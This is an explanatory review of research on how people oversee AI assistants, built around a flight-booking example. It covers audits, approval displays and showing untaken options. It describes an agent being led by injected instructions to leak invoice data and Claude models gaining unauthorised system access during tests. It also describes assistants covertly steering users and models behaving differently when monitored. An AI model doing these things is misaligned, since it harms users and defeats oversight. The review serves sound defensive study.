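With the colour photographs, people later identified about five in six of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their *d′* for telling swapped pairs from the others was 2.7, slightly better than the 2.5 the traveller was aiming for by counting bookings. Their pupils also widened when a swapped picture appeared, which suggests surprise, whether or not they reported the swap. Many who hadn't reported a swap said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

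The result for faces is weaker. People identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't reported, and *d′* was 1.2. They may have forgotten some faces by then. Grassi and colleagues also swapped eight pictures per person, which gave people more chances to become suspicious. They acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to experiments with sleight of hand. Choice blindness therefore looks less common than the early experiments suggested, but it probably occurs with unfamiliar faces.

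A traveller who sees a 10.15 booking and thinks "I must have asked for that" still has a standard, but blames themselves for the mismatch. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone counting complaints would mistake their silence for approval.

These experiments also concern mild preferences between unfamiliar things. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands noticed about 85% of swaps. Everyone in the experiments had compared two options and chosen one before the swap. None of the experiments tested the situation of a traveller who receives a single pick and may never have made a choice that the pick could contradict.

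### Preferences that move towards the assistant

An assistant can also influence a standard that the user already has. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* describes three laboratory experiments on whether a system's recommendations affect how much people like things. In two of them, people rated television programmes straight after watching, so they did not have to guess what the programmes were like. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues report later experiments on such ratings in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*. They found that showing recommendations as graphics instead of numbers reduced the bias the recommendations caused, but none of the designs removed it. Users' own ratings partly reflect what a recommender suggested, so they are a doubtful check on it.

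Writing assistants can shift opinions too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers instructed to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion in the other direction, and both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations.

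Most people thought the suggestions were balanced. Only 30% noticed a slant when the assistant contradicted their own view, and 10% when it supported it. People seem to have judged the assistant's balance partly by their own opinion, so an assistant that persuades someone may make its slant harder for them to see. However, the comparison is between different people, and the researchers asked about their earlier views only after the task, when the assistant had already slightly affected the answers.

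Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that experiment, fixed this problem in a 2026 study. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in all. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted towards its position. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain the result.

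In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote without the assistant didn't change their position, while those who used it moved towards the assistant's. Most of them said that the assistant was balanced and hadn't influenced them. Telling them that it was biased, either before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift.

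Preferences about flights may not shift the way opinions about fracking do, but if they did, steering would be much harder to detect. The traveller who complains about 10% of ordinary flights and 60% of steered ones needs 69 bookings to tell bias from error. If they get used to the sponsor's airline and complain about only 30% of steered flights, they need about 386. If they come to complain about steered flights no more often than ordinary ones, no number of bookings is enough. Their standard may also change during the years it takes to make these bookings.

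### When warnings help

Warnings worked better in three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants played doctors and classified tissue samples as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells were more common. In the assisted groups, an AI gave advice on the first 60 samples and made systematic errors, either missing the disease or finding it where there was none. Participants then classified 25 more samples alone, to test whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

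People who were warned about possible errors followed less of the bad advice and picked up less of the bias. People were also more cautious when told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time. But in the third experiment, even people who were warned about the AI made more errors than people who never used it.

The warning may have helped here because the task had a right answer that participants could check. Anyone who doubted the AI could look at the cells again. Someone who doubts an assistant's suggestions about the death penalty has only their own opinion to go back to, and the assistant may already have influenced it. If this explanation is correct, a warning would help the traveller check whether a cheaper flight exists, but not decide whether the 10.15 departure is worth the extra money to them.

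### Loss of practice

People's standards also depend on skill. A traveller who stops comparing fares loses track of prices and may get worse at finding them.

*Borrowed or kept?* describes a randomised experiment on whether using AI affects how well people reason without it. All participants first wrote an essay unaided. Next, one group wrote another essay without AI, a second came up with its own ideas and had AI help, and a third largely adopted what the AI wrote. Everyone then worked unaided again.

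| Group | Change in unaided score, on a scale of 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| No AI | −0.02 |
| Own ideas, with AI help | +0.17 |
| Adopted the AI's work | −0.49 |

The third group's drop may not reflect a loss of skill. The group without AI had just written an essay, while most of the third group hadn't, so the third group may only have been less warmed up. If warm-up were the only cause, the group without AI should also have done better than the second group. It didn't, though that isn't conclusive. The researchers suggest adding a group that does something unrelated in the middle phase. The main analysis also included only 659 of the 900 people who started, and dropouts could have made the groups less comparable.

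The experiment measured people's reasoning immediately after they used AI, so it can't show what happens after years of delegation. People may also lose one skill and keep another, as some students in the space capsule seemed to. For example, a traveller might forget how to use an airline's website but still recognise a bad fare.

### Learning or drift

A changed preference may also be an improvement. Someone who has always taken the cheapest flight may find that they arrive in a much better mood when the assistant books a later one. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* suggests that the best choice might sometimes be one the user doesn't want at first but is glad of on reflection. An assistant that makes such choices is aligned under the definition used here.

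However, someone whose preferences have merely drifted towards the assistant's may be just as satisfied. After two years of late flights, a traveller may say they prefer them, whether they learned something about themselves or just got used to the airline that pays the commission. Asking them to reflect doesn't settle which, because they reflect with their current preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) raises the same question, because it found that talking to an AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen to talk to one. They may have learned what such a conversation is like, or become used to the idea.

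One reasonable test is whether the person keeps the new preference after learning what else was available and why the assistant chose as it did. The e-book experiment came close to this by revealing which books were sponsored, but people who then gave up their book may have acted out of resentment.

Delegation might also protect people's standards by freeing their attention. Nobody can form a considered view about every flight and breakfast cereal, and travellers who leave the flight to the assistant can spend the evening choosing a hotel. When they don't mind which flight they take, they lose little by having no standard. The argument is weaker when they would mind if they saw the alternatives, because they can't identify those cases without looking at some alternatives. Steering can also cost them £20 a trip on flights they are otherwise indifferent to. And people may use the free time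 for something other than choosing, which could be a good use of it but wouldn't improve their standards.

Researchers could separate learning from drift with an experiment that combines features of several of these studies:

1. Weeks beforehand, people choose flights from full menus, which records their preferences before they use an assistant.
2. The researchers randomly give each person an assistant that favours early flights, one that favours late flights, or one that favours neither but makes ordinary mistakes.
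3. Within each of these groups, some people see a full menu, some a shortlist and some a single pick, and for others the assistant books unasked.
4. After many trips, everyone chooses from full menus again without an assistant.
5. The researchers explain what each assistant favoured and what it passed over, then let people choose once more.
6. They repeat the test some weeks later.

If people's preferences drift, those with the early assistant will come to prefer early flights and those with the late assistant late ones. If they learn what suits them, their choices should depend more on whether they are early risers than on which assistant they had. Learning could also make the groups choose differently, because people who have taken only late flights know little about early ones. The third assistant helps with this problem because its users try both kinds, and it also makes it possible to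 count false alarms.

The last step matters because some shifts fade. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the face experiment in Singapore and found that people's preferences moved towards the faces they were led to believe they had chosen. The change lasted minutes, but not days or weeks.

Such an experiment would need about 3,700 people, each of whom would have to take enough flights to form a habit. Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, by the same standards as for the bookings, takes about 310 people per group, and testing three assistants with four ways of presenting the choice requires 12 groups.

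## Does showing the options not taken help users notice?

Travellers who have lost track of fares, or never knew them, could still judge an assistant's pick if they saw the options it didn't choose. The assistant could show these after making its pick, so travellers would keep much of the convenience of delegating.

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) designed and tested displays that show the options an agent didn't take. They give the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a price, and the teacher checks that it matches the website before telling the agent to buy. On arrival the teacher has to pay a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The price was correct for the question the teacher asked, so checking it didn't reveal the problem.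 Showing the price for non-residents beside it probably would have revealed it.

### One analysis or several

The experiment used data analysis, where several defensible methods can give very different answers to the same question. Its 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. The two questions were whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and how size affects the outcome of fights between capuchin monkeys. The researchers had nine analyses of each question, with results ranging from positive to negative.

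Participants first said what they expected the answer to be. For one question, they then saw just one of nine analyses, always the one with the lowest or the highest result. For the other, they saw all nine, or only the three with the lowest, middle and highest results. Finally, with the display out of sight, they said what they now believed.

The main measure was *weight of advice*, or how far people move towards what they have seen:

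weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed value − initial belief)

Suppose a traveller thinks a flight to Lisbon usually costs £100, sees one for £150, and raises their estimate to £135. The estimate has moved £35 of the £50 gap, so the weight of advice is 0.7. It would be 0 if they had ignored the fare and 1 if they had adopted it. In the experiment, people who saw several analyses gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight on average. The same drop would lower the traveller's weight of advice from 0.7 to 0.42, and their estimate from £135 to £121.

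| Average change | Several analyses instead of one | Nine analyses instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | −0.28 | −0.08 |
| Distance of final belief from the middle result (standardised) | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Reviewing time | +138 seconds | +26 seconds |
| Mental load from the task itself (scale of 1 to 9) | +0.67 | +0.35 |
| Mental load from the display (1 to 9) | +0.41 | +0.11 |
| Useful mental effort (1 to 9) | +0.18 | −0.17 |

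The fall of 0.28 is a standardised effect of −0.63. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call this very large, but it is medium by the more usual thresholds of 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. The gain from showing nine analyses instead of three was smaller, and could easily be chance because only half the participants saw each version. Showing three looks like a reasonable compromise.

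Seeing conflicting results changed people's best guesses more than their certainty. The range of answers they considered plausible hardly widened.

The experiment also didn't test whether showing alternatives would make people doubt a good answer. Alternatives made people rely less on the single analysis, but that analysis always gave an extreme, unrepresentative result.

Participants rarely thought of alternatives by themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific change, such as a different statistical model, and ten said more vaguely that they would adjust something. One wanted to try other approaches but was "not sure what exactly those would entail". Users can likewise ask about an option an assistant left out, such as taking a train, only if they think of it themselves.

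The alternatives in this experiment were unusually good because they came from BLADE, a benchmark for which expert analysts had worked out defensible ways to answer each question. An agent that lists its own alternatives may miss some, and a misaligned agent may leave out the most revealing ones. The experts' alternatives also all answered the same question. If an assistant finds a wedding invitation and books a flight without being asked, showing the user nine other flights would still omit the option of not going.

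### More of the agent's steps

Many agents already record their steps for users to see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes with such a record. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and lists its steps alongside screenshots.

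In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Only two realised that it had assumed they lived outside Washington State. The agent had asked one of them about this, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. In another task, a participant believed an incorrect record that the agent had added three items to a pizza order, when it had added only two.

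The second study compared three ways of summarising the record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a *specification*, which combined a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy with a list of assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants correctly judged it wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which could explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew the most attention to the process.

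Participants liked the list of assumptions, partly because it hinted at other options. One participant complained that citations keep users on the agent's own path, so they can't check it against other sources.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the specification to the full record. Twelve new participants used it for some tasks and the ordinary record for others. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

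| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They also rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the new interface, which accounts for the whole gain. The new interface therefore helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it made them surer of the wrong answers they accepted.

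The checklist's green ticks may have caused some of this false confidence, because the agent's record could show a requirement as met when it wasn't. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

A record of the agent's steps can help users find a mistake in one of them, but it helps less when every step is sound and the agent should have looked elsewhere. Every participant in the third study felt that the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

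The path-map experiment had different tasks and measured beliefs rather than errors caught, so it doesn't prove that showing alternatives works better than showing steps. But there is some reason to expect that it would for flights. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced *overreliance* (accepting an AI's output when you should have questioned it) only if checking took less effort than doing the task. Comparing a £140 fare with a £120 one takes seconds, while reading the record of a search could take longer than doing the search.

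### Deciding first

Showing alternatives doesn't help people who accept the AI's pick without looking at the other options. *Cognitive forcing* is meant to prevent this by making people think before they can accept an answer, for example by asking them to decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and got the ingredient wrong a quarter of the time.

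In the first forcing design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Found the right ingredient |
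|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing helped, with no significant difference between the three designs, but people still did much worse than they would have without the AI. Forcing also barely changed accuracy across all the questions (57% compared with 56%). The AI was right three-quarters of the time, so these figures imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. People may have rejected some good suggestions or never clicked to see them.

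People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so companies have little commercial reason to adopt them. These designs also mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. It also notes that no known study has tested forcing as a defence against manipulation in longer conversations with an AI.

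In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some answered questions about what the plan assumed, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, and others got no questions. The questions about assumptions led to less overreliance than the "what if" questions, but neither kind differed significantly from no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, accuracy was lower with the questions about assumptions than with none.

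The traveller could decide first by writing down how much they would pay for a later start before they see the assistant's pick. This would give them a standard that the pick hadn't influenced, even if they still accepted most picks. It wouldn't work for a flight the assistant books unasked, because the traveller doesn't know there is anything to decide.

### Reasons for and against

A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason the assistant chose one option over another, such as the 10.15 flight over the 8.30. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations on 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters. The AI was right 71% of the time.

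One character was a retired woman who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility, and the AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed the merits of pilates. In the contrastive explanation, the AI said that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility. The researchers used the choices others had made without help to predict which alternative would tempt people.

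When participants later worked alone, those who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% of the answers right, compared with 39% of those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had never had the AI's help. The contrastive explanations apparently taught participants something about how to choose, at least in the short term. An assistant that explains its picks this way might help the traveller keep their own standard for judging options.

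But contrastive explanations didn't make people better at rejecting bad advice. People followed the AI's wrong suggestions 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Another group, who decided first and then saw a contrast with their own choice, followed them 59% of the time.

The design of the experiment may partly explain this. Whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong, the predicted alternative was wrong too, so people were comparing two wrong options. A traveller would have the same problem if a misaligned assistant explained why it chose the £140 flight over a worse one at £160.

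Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a larger change called *evaluative AI*. The system gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the user, without recommending one. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that takes a picture of skin and gives evidence for and against each possible cancer diagnosis. A flight-booking assistant might point out that the 5.50 flight is the cheapest but means getting up at four, and that the 10.15 costs £45 more but allows a normal night's sleep.

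This takes more effort than accepting a recommendation, as *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges, and it suits important decisions for which people have time. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better when people face very many decisions. In the experiment reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the approach didn't improve decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

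An assistant can steer users even without recommending an option. The persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment attached most of its caveats to the books it wasn't promoting, and an assistant could do the same in a list of pros and cons.

### Who picks the alternatives

In all these designs, an assistant that decides which alternatives the user sees can surround its pick with weaker ones. Such a display could be worse than showing the pick alone. In the path-map experiment, the sample of three always included the lowest and highest results, so people could see how much the answers varied. If an agent showed the three highest results instead, they would seem to confirm one another.

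One remedy is to draw the alternatives shown at random. Suppose one of the nine untaken fares is better than the assistant's pick. A misaligned assistant could leave it out every time, but a random draw of three would include it a third of the time. The traveller in the earlier example, who recognises every better flight, would then need 68 bookings to detect steering, instead of 22, with the false-alarm rate still below 5%. Without the draw, though, they might never see a better flight. Someone other than the assistant would have to make the draw, from a list the assistant couldn't edit.

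None of these studies tested random alternatives with an assistant that was steering people. The experiment on contrastive explanations came closest, since one group saw an alternative drawn at random. That group followed the AI's wrong suggestions 54% of the time instead of 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were only seven exercises, so even a random one was often fairly sensible. A random draw from thousands of fares would mostly produce flights nobody wants, so it would need to be limited to flights that meet the traveller's conditions.

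Users can also find alternatives themselves. The assistant then doesn't control what they see, but they have to do some of the work they had hoped to avoid. These studies don't measure how much this helps. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants could search the web with both interfaces, so there was no comparison group without search. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. Links make it easier to check elsewhere, but the assistant also chooses the links.

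An independent assistant could do the searching instead. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested second opinions in three experiments in which people used an AI's help to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first, 428 people saw the AI's prediction either alone or with another person's judgement. Those with a second opinion followed the AI less both when it was wrong and when it was right, so their accuracy didn't change significantly.

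People seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling good predictions from bad ones. When the AI was wrong, even a second opinion that agreed with it made people less likely to follow the AI's prediction.

In the second experiment, some of the 516 participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI model. The results were much the same. But those opinions came from the same collection of human judgements as before, so the experiment tested the effect of the label rather than of a real second AI. A second assistant might also share the first one's mistakes if both run on the same model, or its bias if the same airline pays them both.

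In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed fewer wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones, though only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Asking may work better because people can save it for cases that look doubtful. Participants could see when the AI's prediction didn't fit the review in front of them, but a traveller who sees a plausible £140 fare may have no reason to ask for a second opinion.

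## Can checking some decisions replace watching all of them?

A traveller who checks only the fares that look suspicious will miss cases where the assistant steers them towards a plausible one. Checking every fare would catch more of this steering, but would mean doing most of the work they had handed over. A compromise is to examine a few randomly chosen decisions thoroughly.

### Random audits

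Suppose the traveller checks a share *a* of the assistant's decisions, and the assistant steers a share *g* of them. When a steered decision comes up for checking, the traveller recognises the steering with probability *d*. The chance of catching at least one steered choice in *n* decisions is then

1 − (1 − *agd*)ⁿ

If the traveller checks 5% of decisions, the assistant steers 20% of them, and a check reveals steering 80% of the time, *agd* is 0.008. The traveller then has about a 55% chance of catching the steering at least once in 100 decisions, and a 91% chance in 300. If the traveller checks 20% of decisions instead, the chance is about 96% in 100.

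An assistant that books ten flights a year takes ten years to make even 100 decisions. Audits are more useful for choices it makes often, such as which groceries to buy. If it picks 30 items a week, it makes 300 choices in ten weeks, and the customer has to examine only about 15 of them.

Because the formula multiplies *a* by *d*, a check that reveals half as much is half as useful. A few careful checks can therefore work as well as many hasty ones. They may also suit people better, since participants in the flight simulator monitored well when they had no other task.

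Catching one bad choice does not show that the assistant is biased. The last column of this table assumes that a check of an aligned assistant finds a better option 5% of the time, as in the earlier examples.

| Share checked | Decisions | Average number of checks | Chance of catching a steered choice | Chance of finding a better option when the assistant is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 55% | 22% |
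| 5% | 300 | 15 | 91% | 53% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 96% | 63% |

To tell bias from error, the traveller has to count how many checks reveal a better option, as with the bookings. The misaligned assistant makes ordinary mistakes as well as biased choices, so the traveller finds a better option in about 20% of checks. By the same standards as before, the traveller should become suspicious after finding four better options in 27 checks. If the traveller checks 5% of decisions, it takes about 540 decisions to reach 27 checks.

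The traveller has to choose which decisions to check at random. If they check only expensive trips, the assistant can steer the cheap ones and the audit will never show it. The traveller also needs a complete list of decisions to draw from, and a log of the assistant's actions isn't enough because it won't include refunds the assistant failed to claim.

### When an agent should pause

In a task with many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, so the user may want the agent to pause for checks along the way. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where those pauses should go.

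The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip. When the final result looked wrong, people usually read the record from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

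The researchers' model looks for the schedule that takes the least time. If the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next pause comes after step *j*, the expected time from then on is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*₀*R*(*j*) + Σ *P*ₘ(*D*ₘ + *F*ₘ + *R*(*m* − 1))

Here *C* is the time it takes to confirm the work, and *P*₀ is the chance that every step since *i* is correct. *P*ₘ is the chance that the first error came at step *m*, *D*ₘ is the time the user needs to find it, and *F*ₘ is the time needed to have it fixed and redone. *R*(*k*) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task once the user has confirmed step *k*. The last step always ends in a check, so the program starts there and works backwards.

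In one example, an agent had a 70% chance of getting each of its first two steps right, 90% for the third, and 85% for each of the last two. All the time requirements were equal. Once the user had confirmed the first step, the best points to pause were after the second, third and fifth steps.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people who supervised simulated agents as they shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the model's pauses than with a single check at the end (an average of 229 seconds versus 265). The pauses shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the pauses.

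The saving seems to come only from tasks that contained an error, since pauses just take time when the agent makes none. By the model's accuracy figures, agents would finish only about a third of these tasks without an error, in line with benchmarks at the time. Newer agents are more reliable, so they would pause less often under the model.

The model also makes four assumptions:

- The result is clearly right or wrong.
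- The user doesn't know the task well, so has to review it from the start.
- An error affects later steps.
- Once the user has confirmed a step, everything before it is correct.

The first assumption often fails when an assistant steers the user. In two of the hotel bookings that the eight people supervised, they missed an error because it wasn't clear what counted as one. The agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which may or may not have suited the user.

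Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimates of the agent's accuracy as it succeeds or the user corrects it. This could make a misaligned agent look better than it is. If the user keeps accepting hotels that pay a commission, the estimates will rise and the agent will pause less often. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that future versions could require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent seems, which would limit this problem.

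### Approving consequences

Pausing for approval at the right moment doesn't help much if the screen leaves out what the user needs to know. Approval requests usually describe the agent's next step, and a step that looks harmless can complete something the user has forbidden.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

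Their alternative display quotes the user's original restriction and describes the combined effect of the agent's steps. In this case, it shows that the file contains data from the raw invoices and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user can open the events behind that description. Separate software records those events as they happen, so the display doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did.

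Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction. The *d′* values follow from the approval rates.

| What the display showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | *d′* | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of that step as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 s |
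| Those details, the restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33.2 s |

People became a little more suspicious with each display, but they also got better at telling forbidden requests from allowed ones. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain, because only 20 people used each display. After adjustment, the fourth display reduced forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range is from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 forbidden requests with the fourth display and the same number with the log.

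The study assumed that the descriptions were correct. In a separate test, the software that produces them detected 107 of 120 violations. When the researchers stopped it from comparing the agent's actions with the user's restriction, it caught 30 of the 80 violations that built up over several steps, down from 69. A user who hasn't said what they want to avoid may therefore get little help from this kind of display.

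Steering also builds up over decisions that look harmless one at a time, so a similar display might expose it. Before the traveller approves a £140 ticket, the screen could show that this would be their ninth flight in ten with the same airline, and that the ten together cost £210 more than the cheapest flights that met their conditions. The study didn't test this, and the software would need a record of the fares the agent passed over.

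### Planted failures

Half the requests in that study were forbidden, so people had reason to stay alert. In ordinary use they might go months without finding anything wrong. Airport security has the same problem, since very few passengers carry weapons. Software therefore inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. Screeners get regular practice, and their managers learn how many threats they miss.

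Planted failures could also help the traveller estimate *d*, the chance that a check reveals steering, which the audit formula needs. If a testing service occasionally slipped in a bad fare, and the traveller caught 16 out of 20, *d* would be about 80% for fares of that kind. It could be much lower for real steering if the planted fares were easier to spot.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested planted failures in training. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid give some wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who hadn't. The training reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it. The effect may also wear off, since there were hints in the programming experiment that alertness after a visible failure is short-lived. An assistant's users would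 therefore probably need planted failures from time to time.

Planted failures have drawbacks outside a laboratory. The service has to stop the purchase if the traveller accepts the bad fare. A company that tests its own users might plant only obvious failures, which would leave the users overconfident. Users who know about the tests might also dismiss real steering as another test, much as some people dismissed the swaps in the choice-blindness experiments.

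### Undo periods and outside examiners

A check is more useful if the user can still act on what they find. An assistant could wait a day before it pays for a flight, or buy a ticket that the traveller can cancel within a day. In both cases the traveller gets the flight if they do nothing, so the extra day helps only if they check the booking. If they open half the confirmations before the deadline and recognise 80% of the steered flights they see, they can stop or cancel 40% of the steered flights.

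Undoing a choice may not restore the alternatives. The traveller may get a refund for the £140 ticket and find that the £95 flight has sold out. A check after the deadline comes too late to change the booking, but it still provides evidence about the assistant. The traveller could get that evidence and still have a chance to change the booking by drawing the audit sample on the day of purchase.

A consumer organisation with access to many people's logs could also check bookings. It could cover far more of them than any one traveller and pool what it found. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a large search of this kind. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had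 left some transcripts out. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case, from January, among the missing transcripts.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found no other cases as severe. METR didn't find the fourth case itself, but Anthropic might have overlooked it for longer if it hadn't had to hand over its records. The case came to light about seven months after it happened, so logs are evidently better for learning how a system behaves than for preventing harm.

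Steering would be harder to search for than internet access. A public web address in a transcript definitely shows internet access, but a steered booking looks like any other. An outside examiner would need to know which fares the assistant found, how it ranked them, and which ones paid a commission. Some of this information would have to come from a record the assistant couldn't edit.

### What European law requires

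The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the full text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, especially one that gives information or recommendations for people's decisions. Providers can build the safeguards into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

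The rule covers only high-risk systems. The National Law Review's examples include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The rule would probably cover a recruiter's software that shortlists three of 60 applicants, but probably not a traveller's booking assistant.

It also doesn't apply yet. The obligations for stand-alone systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. According to Data Protection Report (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027, and the obligations for AI built into products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

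Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much, since many of the students in the space capsule followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. The power to reverse a decision helps only if the overseer notices a problem. Article 14 doesn't specifically require providers to measure how many errors overseers miss, or to show the recruiter the 57 applicants who didn't make the shortlist. A provider could do both to make oversight more effective.

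### Behaving the same when nobody checks

All these checks depend on the assistant behaving the same whether or not anyone is checking. Suppose it steers 20% of the decisions that nobody checks but only 1% of those the traveller checks. With a 5% audit rate, the chance of catching any steering in 300 decisions falls from 91% to 11%, although the assistant still steers about 19% of all its decisions.

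According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this for all six models they compared in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did, helping when that information was correct and hurting when it was wrong.

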